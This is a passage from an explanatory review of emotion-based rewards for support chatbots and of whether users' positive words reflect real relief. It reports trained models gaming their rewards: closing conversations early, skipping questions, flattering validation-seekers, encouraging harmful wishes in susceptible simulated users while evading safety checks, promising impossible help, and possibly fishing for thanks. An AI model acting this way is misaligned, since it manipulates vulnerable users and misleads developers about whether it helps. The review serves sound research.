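### Why approval comes late in a conversation

Another team at Meta found similar habits linked to thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up, and then examined what those predictors had learned.

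Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the concrete answer that came later. The predictors therefore learned to score long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages, which has little to do with the reply being scored.

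Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictors are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Their finding comes from the same company as Meta's heart experiment, so it is not an independent replication, but it concerns a different product and button.

Rewarding positive replies may also help explain why agents leave out questions. When a question leads someone to explain why they dread going home, their reply is unlikely to express positive emotion, so the question is unlikely to be rewarded. Any positive reply comes after the suggestion that follows, so the suggestion gets the reward.

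Version 12, one of the 15, failed in a way that the heart-trained chatbot did not. It won more than 70% of comparisons according to a reward model, but engagement fell when real users tried it, and its replies were unusually full of emojis. The training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. In the heart experiment, real users did press the button more often, as predicted. Better prediction would have fixed version 12, but it would not fix a chatbot that gets hearts from real users for things other than help.

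### Why thanks is cheaper than relief

To relieve someone's distress, an agent usually has to find out what is wrong and then offer something that changes how the person sees the problem or deals with it. This can take many messages, and the benefit may not appear until the next day. But a polite person may thank an agent that hasn't helped, just as people thank a shop assistant who couldn't find their size.

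A positive reply can be even easier to get, because people tend to match the tone of the message they're answering. That may be why users in Jaques and colleagues' study reacted so positively to the cheerful agent even though they rated it so poorly.

A simple model shows what follows for training. Let $s(y)$ be the average positive-affect score of what the user writes after the agent's reply $y$, and suppose that it has three parts:

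$$s(y)=s_{\text{relief}}(y)+s_{\text{courtesy}}(y)+s_{\text{echo}}(y)$$

The first part comes from real relief, the second from politeness, and the third from the user's echoing the agent's tone. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which weights each reply by $e^{s(y)/\beta}$, the average of the relief part shifts, for small changes, by

$$\Delta_{\text{relief}}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_{\text{relief}},\,s)}{\beta}$$

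where the covariance is taken over the replies that the starting model would write. If the three parts vary independently of one another, the covariance reduces to a variance, and each part $i$ rises by

$$\Delta_i\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}{\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the part of the score that varies most between candidate replies fastest, even if that part matters little to the user. Candidate replies from the same model can easily range from flat to gushing. They probably differ much less in how much they relieve someone who has just lost a job, since no reply can restore the job.

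The table uses invented figures and sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

| Part of the score | Standard deviation across replies | Variance | Rise after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Courtesy | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Echo | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| Whole score | – | 0.0129 | 0.129 |

The score goes up by 0.129, and relief provides only 3% of that. A developer watching the average would see excellent progress.

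The parts are unlikely to be independent, and how they are related determines whether training helps or harms. If cheerful replies tend to bring slightly less relief, with a correlation of −0.3 between relief and echo, the covariance is −0.0006. This is larger in magnitude than relief's variance of 0.0004, so relief falls while the score rises. With a correlation of +0.3, relief would rise by 0.010, two and a half times as much as when the parts are independent.

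Supporters and critics of these rewards could both accept this model but disagree about whether that correlation is positive or negative. Nobody has measured it for a support agent, because that requires measuring relief independently of the wording of the user's reply.

### How selection spreads a rare habit

A habit doesn't have to be common at the start for training to spread it. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's replies contain a farewell, that the model writes $n$ candidate replies each time, and that a farewell always wins if there is one. The share of winners with a farewell is

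$$p'=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.72\%$ and $n=4$, this gives about 2.85%. If the model then learned to write farewells at that rate, a second round would raise the share to about 11% and a third to about 37%.

The first of these figures is very close to the 2.8% in Meta's aggressive version, but this arithmetic doesn't explain Meta's result. Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps, and if it had favored farewells every time, they would have become dominant almost immediately. It must have favored them only some of the time, with the helpfulness reward, the safety reward and the KL penalty all discouraging them.

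### Encouraging what the user wants to hear

An unwanted goodbye is mostly an irritation, but an agent can do more serious harm when a user is pleased by something that is bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, which imitates therapy, a user describes a problem and a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent. The chatbot, a small model named Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replies once.

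Another copy of the same model then takes the user's point of view and scores the reply. The scale has ten points, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's shorter account of the work. Each round of training made the highest-scoring replies more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

When all the simulated users liked support for their harmful wishes, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences within a few rounds and began to encourage the wishes. It sometimes added practical advice on acting on them. Williams and colleagues partly built in this outcome by designing users who would reward it. Still, the model had already gone through safety training and almost never behaved like this at the start, and it found the behavior only through random variation in its replies.

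In their next, more worrying experiment, they made only some users susceptible, with background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

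Safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected:

| Safeguard or check | What happened in the therapy setting |
|---|---|
| Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Little reduction in harmful replies, but better scores on safety tests |
| Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data | Removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn from borderline cases that passed |
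| Testing the finished chatbot for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear | With 2% of users susceptible, no difference from the original model |

Larger models were not immune. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful encouragement. That seems likely for a product with millions of users, but we don't know how large the minority is or how clearly a real chatbot could recognise its members. The reward was also a rating, not the emotion in a written reply. Someone who wants permission to start drinking again would presumably write back more happily after getting it, in which case an emotion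 classifier would reinforce the same behaviour.

### When the agent can't tell who wants flattery

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an emotion reward by training agents on RLVER's emotion score with its 500 seeker profiles. About a quarter of those seekers privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied that share between 0% and 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

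They then gave each agent 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had found half of the posters at fault. They mainly measured how often an agent told a poster that they were not in the wrong without naming any fault of theirs. An agent could also comfort the poster without judging them, so it didn't have to choose between endorsing and criticising them.

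Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without any validation-seekers left this almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. Endorsement rose with every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix, by about three points according to one language-model judge and about four according to another. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and each judge matched at least 96% of the labels they agreed on.

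Had the agent lost the ability to see who was at fault, or had it lowered its standard for telling people they were right? To find out, Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory, a method for separating how well someone distinguishes two cases from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters that the agent endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault posters that it endorses, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

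$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

$d'$ measures how well the agent distinguishes the two groups, and $c$ measures how strict it is about endorsing anyone. The untrained model, with $H=0.61$ and $F=0.34$, has $d'$ of about 0.69 and $c$ of about 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ slightly, by 0.12. With those changes, the formulas imply that the agent would endorse about 79% of the blameless posters and 50% of those at fault. It distinguished the two groups as well as before, but had become much more likely to tell posters in both groups that they were right.

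Training increased endorsement of at-fault posters almost as much when they asked for honesty as when they didn't. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong. Endorsement rose by 11 percentage points with that request and by 13 points without it.

This differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, and Zhang and colleagues can largely explain why. When they let the agent see each seeker's goal during training, it endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. An agent learns to flatter the people who want flattery if it can identify them, and otherwise learns to flatter more in general.

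Rewarding agents with a language model's rating of the whole conversation has the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with such a rating, without instructing the model to favour agreement, the effect of the validation-seekers shrank from 17 percentage points to 13 for posters who had asked for honesty. The rated conversations included the seekers' pleased reactions, which probably influenced the ratings.

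They also tested other teams' released empathetic models. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models, including three trained in the RLVER project, endorsed them more often than the models they started from. The rise was only three to six points for one RLVER agent, and each released model differs from its starting point in several ways, so the validation-seekers may not be the cause. All the evidence comes from simulated seekers and single replies to Reddit posts, and the effect varied a lot between training runs.

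A sample conversation from RLVER suggests that an agent can also please a simulated seeker by promising things a language model can't do. The seeker is upset that colleagues rejected an idea, and the agent offers, as a friend might, to get something to eat together later and go over the idea that night. The seeker eventually writes, "With your support, I'm feeling way better." Earlier, the seeker thanks the agent but immediately adds that it still hasn't found what it wanted, somebody who believes in it. Wang and colleagues present the conversation as an example of their agent's style, and one conversation can't show how common such promises are.

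### Observed and suspected routes

The table sorts the ways of raising a score by the strength of the evidence for them.

| Route | Why it could raise the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the conversation early | People often show approval at the end | Observed live, in a general chatbot (Han and colleagues) |
| Upbeat wording that invites upbeat answers | People tend to match the tone of a message | Observed live, in general chat (Han and colleagues; Jaques and colleagues) |
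| Avoiding questions | Questions earn little approval and may bring sad answers | Observed live, in a general chatbot (Han and colleagues) |
| Endorsing what the user wants to do or believe | Agreement is pleasant to hear | Observed in simulation (Williams and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) |
| Promising things the agent can't do | Offers of help sound caring | Observed in simulation, in one sample conversation (Wang and colleagues) |
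| Steering off painful subjects | Happier subjects bring happier answers | Inferred |
| Asking whether the user feels better | It is polite to say yes | Inferred |

All seven routes are still predictions for a service whose users arrive in distress, because even the observations from live systems come from chatbots for the general public.

The table leaves out MoEL's stock phrases and the endless questions from one of Jaques and colleagues' agents, because an emotion reward caused neither.

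Steering users away from painful subjects is the most plausible of the inferred ways to raise the score, and it could be hard to notice. When a widow mentions her husband's funeral, an agent could learn to ask about her grandchildren instead, so gently that neither she nor a developer reading the transcript would object.

### Has any support agent learned to fish for thanks?

A support agent could raise its score by prompting users to thank it, though no experiment has shown an agent learning to do this. After each suggestion, it could ask, "Does that help a little?" A considerate user would say yes and thank it, to avoid telling someone who is trying to be kind that they have failed. The classifier would then give the grateful reply a high score. Good supporters also ask whether they are helping, so the question alone would prove nothing. The warning sign would be an agent that asked it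 more and more as training went on while the rest of its support stayed the same.

Fishing for positive replies could increase an agent's reward only if the reward depends on a live, simulated or predicted reply. SUPPORTER could not have learned to fish, because it trained on recorded replies. The heart reward doesn't particularly encourage fishing either, since users attach hearts to the chatbot's message and not to their own reply.

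Something similar happens in live use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people who use AI companions report that the companions often express needs of their own, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. But this behavior could come from the character's instructions or from love stories in the model's training data, so it isn't evidence about the effect of rewards.

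*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest live experiment. A small humanoid robot spent 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall, giving directions and chatting with visitors. It chose among six speaking styles (slow, normal or fast, and either concise or detailed) and gradually favoured those that earned more reward. In one set of 480 conversations, it earned a reward when the conversation closed with a farewell, thanks or both. In another 480, it earned one when the visitor gave a rating of at least 6 out of 7.

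The robot learned different habits under the two rewards. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech never led to a farewell or thanks in 17 attempts, whereas each of the other styles did so at least a third of the time. When rewarded for polite endings, the robot almost stopped using those two styles. It kept using slow, concise speech and fast, concise speech, although both did worse than the detailed styles when the reward was the visitor's rating.

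Seventeen attempts is a small number, and each reward was tested on different visitors. Song and colleagues also let the robot learn to adjust only its speed and level of detail, so it could not learn to get more thanks by asking for them.

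## Do positive words show that a person feels better?

An agent can learn to get thanks from users without helping them because people's words don't always match their feelings. This is also true in daily life, where no agent is trying to influence the wording. Psychologists have measured the mismatch by comparing what people write or say with how they report feeling. Counts of positive words are a very weak sign of how an individual feels. Human readers and newer language models do better, though how much better depends on what the person is writing about.

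### Counting emotion words

Most of the older studies use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts the words in a text that appear on fixed lists, such as a list of positive emotion words. It is cruder than an emotion classifier because it largely ignores context.

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) tested LIWC on Facebook posts in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*. They combined four studies in which 311 young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, for 6 to 14 days according to the data record (Kross et al., 2017). People's use of emotion words neither predicted their reported feelings nor was predicted by them. Simulations with more observations did produce significant links, but in three of the six models these ran in the opposite direction to the one expected from theory.

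However, when human judges rated the emotion in the same posts, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt. The posts therefore did contain information about mood, and much of the failure came from the word counts.

Studies of people's usual emotions give word counts slightly more support. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, the correlation between emotion words and scores on a standard emotion questionnaire was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about as low among people who said they often expressed emotions online.

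*The Language of Well-Being* studied everyday speech. The main analysis covered 185 American university students, who wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day, they also received a short survey about their positive and negative emotions. The researchers matched 1,579 survey responses with what the student said in the surrounding three hours. They then tested whether students used more positive words than usual when they felt better than usual.

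They found no such link for positive or negative words, even when they changed the minimum amount of speech required. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting an association as small as 0.11 or 0.12, so any real link is probably weak. It might be stronger in a text chat, because speakers can show their feelings through tone of voice and may not need emotion words. Each report also came with only about 177 words of speech, which is a small sample for a method that counts words.

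The amount students talked was more informative than their emotion words. They talked more when they felt better, with an association of 0.20. They also tended to feel better when they used more words such as "you", "we" and "they", perhaps because they were enjoying someone's company. They tended to feel slightly worse when they said "yeah" and "ok" more than usual. This result could easily be chance, because the researchers tested many categories, but it is a reason not to treat a seeker's agreement as a sign of relief.

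Rewarding an agent for long answers would not be a safe alternative, though, since selecting for them made Pang and colleagues' chatbot less friendly.

### What listeners and readers can detect

To check whether the students' reports were too unreliable for any measure to match, research assistants listened to the same recordings and rated each student's emotions. Their ratings followed the students' own reports fairly well for positive emotion (0.37) and less well for negative emotion (0.16). The recordings therefore contained some information about how the students felt. But the listeners could hear voices as well as words, while an emotion classifier in a text chat has only the words.

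For a week, 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users in Panger's *Emotion in Social Media* (2017) reported their emotions during the day. They also rated the emotion in their own most recent posts, so a reader's misunderstanding could not affect the ratings. The two sets of ratings had a low to moderate correlation, which disappeared when Panger used LIWC to score the posts instead.

These results suggest that information gets lost twice, first when a person puts a feeling into words and again when a program turns the words into a score. A better classifier can reduce only the second loss. Panger's design probably exaggerates the first, though, because it compares a few posts with a person's feelings over a whole week, and moods change within a week.

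### How much do newer models recover?

*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) provides good evidence that modern language models can infer far more about how a person feels from their writing than word counts can. People wrote down samples of their inner narratives and answered questionnaires about their emotional state. A language model used the narratives to estimate their answers, and its estimates correlated with the real ones at 0.56 to 0.78, depending on the question. That is close to the best possible result, because when people answer the same question again two weeks later, their two answers correlate at only 0.55 to 0.73.

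But these people were writing about their inner lives, and the paper suggests that its figures are probably near the upper limit for text that is less directly about a person's state. A support conversation can contain such text, as when a seeker spends several messages explaining a dispute with a landlord. The model also systematically overestimated the symptoms of people who reported none.

A correlation is easier to judge as a bet. Take two texts at random and guess that the one with the higher score goes with the better feeling. If scores and feelings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance of being right is

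$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The table applies this formula to the results so far. The percentages are approximate because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

| What predicts the feeling | Association | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 50% |
| Emotion words in posts, for usual emotions | 0.1 to 0.2 | 53% to 56% |
| Amount of everyday speech, for positive emotion | 0.20 | 56% |
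| Listeners' ratings of recordings, for positive emotion | 0.37 | 62% |
| Language model's reading of inner narratives | 0.56 to 0.78 | 69% to 78% |

The best defence of emotion-classifier rewards is that a reward can be useful even if it is often wrong about single messages, because training averages over many conversations and random errors mostly cancel out. Research on whole populations seems at first to support this.

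### Why a country's mood is easier to read than a person's

In *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022) compared social media posts with large surveys. For the United Kingdom, they had 1.54 billion tweets and a representative weekly survey of about 2,000 people. Sadness and anxiety in the tweets rose and fell with the survey results. For happiness, a classifier that detects joy matched the survey better than LIWC's positive words did. In the later part of the study, which tested predictions the team had registered in advance, the positive words had no significant correlation with the survey.

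The agreement in Austria was even closer. Over three weeks, readers of an online newspaper reported 268,128 times whether they had felt mostly positive or negative the day before. The daily results correlated at 0.93 with the sentiment of posts in the newspaper's forum. For Austrian tweets, the correlation was 0.63 on the same day and 0.90 with the tweets lagged by a day.

Such figures are compatible with almost no link at the level of one person. Suppose the day's news changes everyone's mood by an amount $D$. A person's feeling $F$ also depends on their own circumstances, $P$. The score of a text, $S$, also depends on everything else that affects wording, $E$, such as the topic or the writer's manners:

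$$F=D+P,\qquad S=D+E$$

Suppose also that $D$ accounts for 1% of the variance in both $F$ and $S$, and that $P$ and $E$ are unrelated. The correlation between one person's feeling and the score of their message is then just 0.01. But if researchers average $N$ survey answers and $N$ messages each day, the personal differences shrink and the correlation between the two averages becomes

$$r_N=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/N}$$

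With 1,000 answers and 1,000 messages a day, this is 0.91. A score can therefore track a country's mood very well even if it is nearly useless for a single message. Metzler and colleagues point out that people who post about other people's emotions may make the population estimate more accurate. In a reward, counting those emotions as the user's own would be an error, because a seeker who writes that her sister is thrilled about a new job may not be thrilled herself.

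The same averaging works for a developer with a million conversations only if the errors in different messages are independent, and training an agent can make them correlated. If the agent learns to ask everyone whether its advice has helped, $E$ rises in every conversation, and averaging will not remove the increase. Even group averages can differ by measure. In a chatbot trial, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), text sentiment rose more in one group than in the other, but the difference in self-reported mood was not significant.

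A reward for emotional support needs to detect a change in how one person feels after a particular reply. Correlations with people's usual emotions, such as the 0.1 to 0.2 for Facebook and Twitter users, are only indirect evidence of such a change. Someone who always writes warmly might be happier than average, yet their warmest messages might not come at their happiest moments. In the speech study, listeners' ratings of positive emotion had an association of 0.37 with changes in a student's mood but only 0.13 with differences between students.

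### Do readers see the emotion the writer meant?

Many emotion classifiers learn from labels that outside readers chose, as in the GoEmotions dataset, so it matters whether readers choose the same labels as writers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who wrote them. The writers labeled each post with any of GoEmotions' 27 emotions or marked it as neutral. Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labeled the same posts.

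Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading here because most emotions are absent from most posts. Two people who both hardly ever choose "relief" will agree nearly all the time without recognising relief in the same posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share that would occur by chance, given how often each person uses the label, then

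$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a writer marks relief in 10 of 100 posts and a reader also marks it in 10, but only two of these are the same posts. They agree on those two and on the 82 that neither marked, or 84% of the posts. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

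In the experiment, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did better than the human readers on most emotions, with an average F1 score of 0.40 out of 1, compared with about 0.3 for people. This is a point in favour of using models as judges, and newer models may do better. But for grief and sadness, which a support agent will often encounter, human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did at least as well as the models.

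Some of the disagreement is over fine distinctions, such as joy versus excitement, that would hardly matter for a reward. But the models' kappa was still only 0.2 to 0.5 when Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups.

Relief was among the hardest emotions for both people and models to recognise, while gratitude was easy when the post contained "thank you". An emotion classifier may therefore detect thanks more reliably than relief, even though a polite person can write "thank you" without feeling any better and relief is the feeling that support is meant to produce.

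The gap between text and feeling may be wider than these figures suggest, because the writers marked the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt when writing. But some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the writers, since the researchers saw no reasonable basis for about 9% of the writers' labels.

Training a classifier on writers' reports of their own feelings would give it a better target. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition that used such data. American service workers wrote essays over several years and rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt each time. But the essays weren't replies to someone trying to help, so they probably contain few examples of polite thanks.

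### Errors that a reward would inherit

The most obvious source of error for a support agent is the user's politeness. Li and colleagues found that many of the posts on which readers and writers disagreed most contained emotional language, though their writers had labeled them neutral. The models labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the writers. Metzler and colleagues suggest that positive words may have tracked happiness so poorly because people use them to bond with others or reassure them, particularly in bad times, but they did not test this directly.

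People also choose their words to make a good impression. In *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?*, Liu, Tov and colleagues (2015) compared the posts of 1,124 Facebook users with their answers to a life-satisfaction questionnaire. Positive words in the latest three months of posts had no significant correlation with satisfaction (0.04), while negative words had a weak one (−0.145). They suggest that people post good news to look good but feel less pressure to post bad news, so the bad news reveals more about how satisfied they are. If the same is true in support conversations, a reward for joy relies on the less informative words.

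Panger's results fit this explanation. On Facebook, the link between posts and daily emotion was weaker for people who paid more attention to self-presentation and privacy. A private chat has no audience of friends, so the problem may be smaller there. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of diary entries in which LIWC's emotion scores consistently matched how people said they felt. But a seeker may still want to seem grateful or capable to a chatbot.

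Simple methods make mistakes with words that have several meanings. In earlier research cited in *The Language of Well-Being*, people checked 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words and judged that about 30% did not carry the intended emotion. "Great" counts as positive even in "a great disaster". Modern classifiers use context and should avoid many of these mistakes, but sarcasm is harder because the sentence may also make sense literally. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express pleasure or annoyance. They write that readers often miss sarcasm, although they don't report how often this happened in their posts.

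Very short messages contain little information about how the writer feels. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) used texts in which students described a current concern, typically in three words. Adding these texts to models of the students' weekly health measures, which included sleep and heart-rate variability, explained between 0.05% and 3.7% more of the variation. This is only indirect evidence about emotion, and the texts had less variation to explain because the health measures changed little from week to week. But many replies in a support chat are just as short, and "ok thanks" could come from someone who feels much better or from someone who has given up on the conversation.

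Readers also better understand people like themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiment, readers who matched the writer's age group, gender and race averaged an F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of the three. The gap is small but statistically significant, even though everyone was in the United States and all the posts were in English. It could reflect dialect, shared experience or both, because the comparison doesn't separate them. Telling the language models about the writer's background improved their labels only marginally.

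## In support conversations, does more positive language go with relief?

People who talk to a therapist have a reason to describe how they feel, so their wording may be better evidence of distress than a Facebook post. Two psychotherapy studies from 2026 partly support this. Clients who use more positive language tend to be less distressed than other clients. But when one client's language becomes more positive than usual, this is only weak evidence that the client feels better, and an emotion reward depends on that kind of change.

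### Negative sessions and distress

In *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) analysed 751 online therapy sessions with 94 clients at a training clinic in California. Before each session, the client filled in the OQ-45, a 45-question measure of distress over the past week. A sentiment model labelled everything the client said from very negative (−2) to very positive (2), and the researchers averaged the labels over the client's speaking time.

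This average had a correlation of −0.31 with overall distress and −0.34 with symptom distress, the part of the questionnaire with items such as "I feel blue". Wording and overall distress therefore share about a tenth of their variance (0.31² ≈ 0.10). If you took two sessions at random and guessed that the one with more negative wording had the more distressed client, you would be right about 60% of the time.

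That is a stronger link than most studies of social media have found, and the topic of the session doesn't seem to fully explain it. Therapists' wording correlated with their clients' wording (0.50) but hardly at all with the clients' distress (−0.02). If gloomy topics explained the whole link, therapists' wording should have correlated with distress too. Faust and colleagues still list the topic among the possible explanations.

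Clients reported their distress before the session, so the correlation means that people who arrive distressed tend to speak more negatively. It doesn't show whether those who spoke more positively left feeling better, which matters for the reward.

The score also covers a whole session, while a reward usually covers one message. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the variance in the scores of single utterances comes from the session as a whole, and that the rest varies independently. If the average of $n$ utterances has a correlation of $r$ with distress, a single utterance has a correlation of

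$$r_1=r\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 100 utterances and an invented $\rho$ of 0.05, the −0.31 shrinks to about −0.08.

Averaging also hides mistakes that would matter in a reward. In an example transcript from Faust and colleagues, a client explains that pausing to observe feelings has led to "less overwhelm". The model labels this as negative, presumably because of the word "overwhelm". One such mistake barely changes the average over a 50-minute session, but if the label were used to reward a single reply, the agent would lose reward for having helped.

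### Happier clients or happier weeks?

*The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026) uses text messages from 6,229 clients of Talkspace, an American company that offers therapy by message. Clients answered depression and anxiety questionnaires about every three weeks. The researchers used 13 tools to measure the average sentiment of each client's messages in each period, then separated differences between clients from changes within a client.

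Let $x_{it}$ be client $i$'s sentiment in period $t$, $\bar x_i$ that client's own average, and $\bar x$ the average of all clients. The model is

$$\text{symptoms}_{it}=\alpha+\beta_B(\bar x_i-\bar x)+\beta_W(x_{it}-\bar x_i)+u_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $u_i$ allows for other lasting differences between clients and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_B$ compares clients with one another. If one client always writes gloomily and is more depressed than another who always writes brightly, that contributes to $\beta_B$. The coefficient $\beta_W$ compares clients with themselves. It measures whether the gloomy client has fewer symptoms in periods when she writes a little less gloomily than she normally does.

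A reward needs the second kind of link, because an agent can't choose which seeker it talks to. The table gives standardised coefficients for five of the tools in the larger part of the data. Negative coefficients mean that more positive wording goes with fewer symptoms.

| Sentiment tool | Client's wording, between clients | Client's wording, within a client | Therapist's wording, within a client |
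|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (word list with rules for context) | −0.40 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (language model) | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| DistilBERT (small neural network) | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Naive Bayes (older statistical classifier) | −0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LIWC (word count) | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Across all 13 tools and both parts of the data, the coefficients ranged from −0.18 to −0.40 between clients and from 0.01 to −0.09 within a client. If we treat −0.09 as a correlation, it corresponds to less than 1% shared variance, and guessing which of two periods was better for a client would succeed about 53% of the time.

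The link's small size is unlikely to be a fluke, because Vartiainen and colleagues registered their analysis in advance for a second group of 2,500 clients and found nearly the same result. The true link may be somewhat stronger, though, because, as they point out, averaging over several weeks can hide quick changes, and most clients completed only three or four symptom reports. What someone writes straight after a helpful reply might be more closely related to how they feel at that moment.

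With some tools, including LIWC, the therapist's wording tracked changes in the client's symptoms better than the client's own wording did. Vartiainen and colleagues think therapists were probably adapting their language to the severity of what clients told them. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding an agent's own positivity, as SUPPORTER's training did, because therapists may have sounded more positive as a result of their clients' improvement. If so, making an agent sound more positive would not improve users' symptoms.

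The best result for sentiment came from an analysis of timing, which found that towards the end of therapy, more negative wording from a client tended to come before worse symptoms, while symptoms rarely predicted later wording. A service could therefore use sentiment as one sign that a client needs more attention. Using it as a reward requires more evidence, because the agent would then be trained to change the sentiment.

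### People can improve without sounding happier

Over about nine weeks, the Talkspace clients' average symptom score fell from 22.2 to 15.2 out of 45. Vartiainen and colleagues found that the clients' negative language decreased over that time, but their positive language did not change significantly.

These clients got better without sounding more joyful, so a reward based on joy could have failed to register their improvement. Less negative wording would have been a better sign, though rewarding it could teach an agent to avoid painful subjects.

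The study included only clients who had completed at least three symptom questionnaires over six weeks or more. This left out people who quit early, whose wording might have followed a different pattern. Some may have written a polite goodbye even though they were leaving because the therapy wasn't helping.

### Can software read patients' messages?

*Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* (Provoost, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2019) had earlier tested whether sentiment software agrees with human readers about what patients write. It used 493 comments that Dutch patients wrote about online exercises, which were combined with therapist meetings to treat their depression. Fifty-two psychology students rated the comments, with about eight ratings per comment.

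The software put 65.9% of the texts in the same category (negative, neutral or positive) as the average reader. It agreed with the average reader almost as much as the students agreed with one another (0.55 versus 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The software did much worse on specific emotions. Agreement was 0.23 for optimism and zero for acceptance, an emotion that good support might well bring about in someone who is grieving. Readers also judged 38 of the 241 texts that the software called positive to be negative, and a reward would reinforce errors of this kind.

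Newer models should do better than this software, which relied on word lists and grammar rules. But Provoost and colleagues noted that even perfect agreement with readers might not be enough, and suggested also testing the software against patients' own judgement. Few researchers had tested wording against outcomes of any kind. *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy* (Laricheva, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 41 studies of counselling conversations published up to 2021, only 12 of which tried to predict how clients fared.

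### Do conversations with Claude end more happily?

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers far more conversations, but it has no reports from the people in them. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from two weeks in April 2025 and identified 131,484 as affective, meaning that people came for things like counselling, coaching, relationship advice or companionship.

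For the sentiment analysis, Anthropic left out role-play and kept only conversations with at least six messages from the user. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the user's sentiment on a five-point scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers compared the first three messages with the last three. On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the most common result was no change. Most changes were close to zero, and sentiment rose more often than it fell.

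Anthropic tested the classifier on three standard collections of labelled text. It correctly labelled 92.4% of film reviews, 84.1% of sentences in a second two-category test, and 67.6% of tweets sorted into three categories, where the best system reached 73.4%. None of these tests used support conversations or writers' own reports of how they felt.

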